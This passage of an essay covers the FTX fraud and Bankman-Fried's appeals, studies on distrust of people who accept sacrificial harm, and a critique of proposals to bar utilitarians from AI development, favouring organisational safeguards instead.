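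When FTX collapsed, MacAskill wrote that he felt rage at Bankman-Fried, if the allegations were true, and hated himself for falling for the deception. In 2024 he told the podcaster Sam Harris that he doubted the fraud came from a careful calculation about the greater good, since any such calculation would have been a very bad one. He thought it looked more like the cases of the white-collar criminals Harvard professor Eugene Soltes had interviewed, many of whom had barely thought about the harm they were doing.

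MacAskill has an obvious interest in an explanation that does not blame his philosophy. The explanation is still plausible, because stealing from customers was a foolish way to raise money for charity. But people who reject firm rules have to rely on their own calculations, and a firm rule against theft would have protected the customers from a bad calculation.

### Repayment and the appeals

Many of FTX's customers have recovered more than 100% of their claims, according to Crowdfund Insider's *US Appeals Court Upholds Conviction of Disgraced FTX Founder Sam Bankman-Fried*. The bankruptcy valued those claims at the low cryptocurrency prices of November 2022, so some customers have less than they would if Bankman-Fried had left their coins alone.

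The repayments also depended on luck. Alameda had invested $500 million in Anthropic, and by the sentencing that stake was worth an estimated $1.4 billion, according to White in *25 years for Sam Bankman-Fried*. Kaplan was not swayed by the repayments, and compared Bankman-Fried to a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas, wins, and expects a lighter sentence for paying his victims back.

The appeals court agreed. It held that he had defrauded customers as soon as he transferred their money, "regardless of how strongly he believed" that he might return it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried*. This seems right morally as well as legally, because the customers had agreed to leave their money in an exchange and he moved it to a hedge fund without asking them.

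Bankman-Fried is still serving his 25-year sentence, and the courts have ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. Kaplan refused him a new trial in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026). The appeals court upheld his conviction on June 12, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon, according to Katersky (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*. President Trump has said he doesn't intend to grant one. Bankman-Fried then petitioned the Supreme Court to decide, among other things, whether evidence about victims' losses belongs in trials like his, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*.

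### Distrust of people who accept sacrificial harm

Most people are wary of anyone who would hurt some to help others, even when that person has done nothing wrong. Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett tested this in *Inference of Trustworthiness From Intuitive Moral Judgments* (2016). Over five studies, participants learned how other people had answered dilemmas such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. They rated those who refused to push him as more moral and more trustworthy. In an economic game, they entrusted more money to someone who refused and were more confident of getting it back.

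Participants also cared how people reached their answers. Among people who chose the sacrifice, they put more trust in those who found the decision hard than in those who found it easy. When the potential victim had said they wanted to live or were willing to die, participants preferred people who respected that wish, even if this meant killing. They seem to have wanted partners who would take other people's wishes seriously, and were not just rewarding a refusal to kill.

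In 2018, Everett and Crockett, with Nadira Faber and Julian Savulescu, separately tested how people react to two parts of utilitarianism, accepting harm to some people for the greater good (instrumental harm) and caring about everyone equally (impartial concern). Participants consistently distrusted people who endorsed instrumental harm. They also disliked the idea of a friend or spouse who cared about everyone equally, but did not object to a political leader who did. In an experiment during the COVID-19 pandemic, with almost 24,000 participants in 22 countries, people trusted leaders less for endorsing instrumental harm and more for endorsing impartial concern.

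These experiments measured whom people trust, and that trust may be misplaced. Valerio Capraro and colleagues found in 2018 that people who refused to sacrifice someone in a dilemma were less generous in economic games than observers expected. Such a refusal may be a poor guide to how someone will treat other people's deposits.

The distrust is still reasonable in one respect. If a banker tells you that he would steal from you for a good enough cause, you can't tell when he will think he has found one. He may never steal, but you would have to keep checking, so it would be sensible to prefer a bank where you didn't have to.

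### Whether to keep utilitarians away from AI

In his AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks calls the influence of utilitarianism on AI development an "insider threat", a security term for dangers from an organisation's own staff. AI companies still depend on individual researchers, some of whom are utilitarians. Once AI can do most of the research itself, Hendrycks writes, "it may make good sense" for the US government to block such people's influence on the public's behalf.

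He doesn't explain what blocking their influence would involve. It could mean firing people for their opinions, or only preventing companies from training AI systems to follow a moral theory that most of the public rejects. The second policy is far easier to defend, because the public has a much stronger legitimate interest in how powerful machines behave than in what an engineer thinks about population ethics.

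Hendrycks can reply that we already judge people by their attitudes when enough is at stake. The American military checks that everyone who handles nuclear weapons is reliable, rather than waiting for someone to misuse one. The threat of punishment doesn't deter someone who expects to bring about a better world, and after an extinction nobody would be left to punish them. Beliefs are also evidence about conduct. Kaplan considered Bankman-Fried's views on risk when assessing what he might do next. Effective altruists accept instrumental harm more readily than other people, at least on questionnaires.

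But Kaplan was sentencing someone a jury had already convicted. Using beliefs to identify dangerous people in advance would work much less well. Suppose 10,000 people work on advanced AI and 1,000 of them are utilitarians. Suppose also that one in 100 of the utilitarians would secretly risk human extinction for the sake of happy AIs, and that one in 1,000 of the others would do so for money, glory or another ideology. Removing every utilitarian would remove ten dangerous people and 990 harmless ones, and leave nine dangerous people in place.

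Even that is too optimistic, because it assumes that people would answer honestly. A utilitarian who thinks lying is wrong would admit her views and lose her job, while one who would deceive the public for the greater good would presumably also deceive the interviewer. The test would remove the more trustworthy of the two, and it might also remove many of the people most worried about extinction.

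The US Constitution is another obstacle. In *United States v. Robel* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred members of certain Communist organisations from working in defence facilities. The Court objected that the law covered inactive members, people who disagreed with the organisation's unlawful aims and people whose jobs weren't sensitive. A ban on utilitarians would be broader still, because utilitarianism is a theory with no membership and no unlawful aims, though somebody might draw an unlawful conclusion from it.

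A government that can exclude people for their moral theory could use the same power against its critics. Public opinion has been wrong about moral questions before, including slavery, and a rule that only people with conventional views may work on AI would make such errors harder to correct.

Hendrycks's objection to impartial concern is also weaker than his objection to gambling with people's lives. He finds it chilling that Singer admires a doctor who considered it a failure of empathy to love his own daughter more than other children. Many people would find that cold in a father, but the trust experiments suggest that they welcome impartial concern in a leader and distrust a willingness to sacrifice people.

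Hendrycks instead recommends Eigenism, the theory that we should care about others in proportion to how closely connected we are to them. It explains why parents may put their own children first. But caring less about strangers doesn't stop someone from harming them, and might make it easier. People on the far side of the world would be safer with an impartial engineer who accepts a firm rule against killing than with an Eigenist who doesn't.

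A government could instead limit what anybody can do alone. A company could require two people from separate teams to approve every release, keep records of who has access to its models, and protect employees who report dangerous plans. These controls would hinder a utilitarian who wanted to free the AIs, a spy, a successionist or an engineer who had taken a bribe, without anyone having to find out what they believed. They would do much less to restrain a chief executive who could rewrite the rules. Only someone outside the company can restrain that executive, and the need is as great when the executive puts everyone at risk for profit as when the motive is the happiness of future minds.
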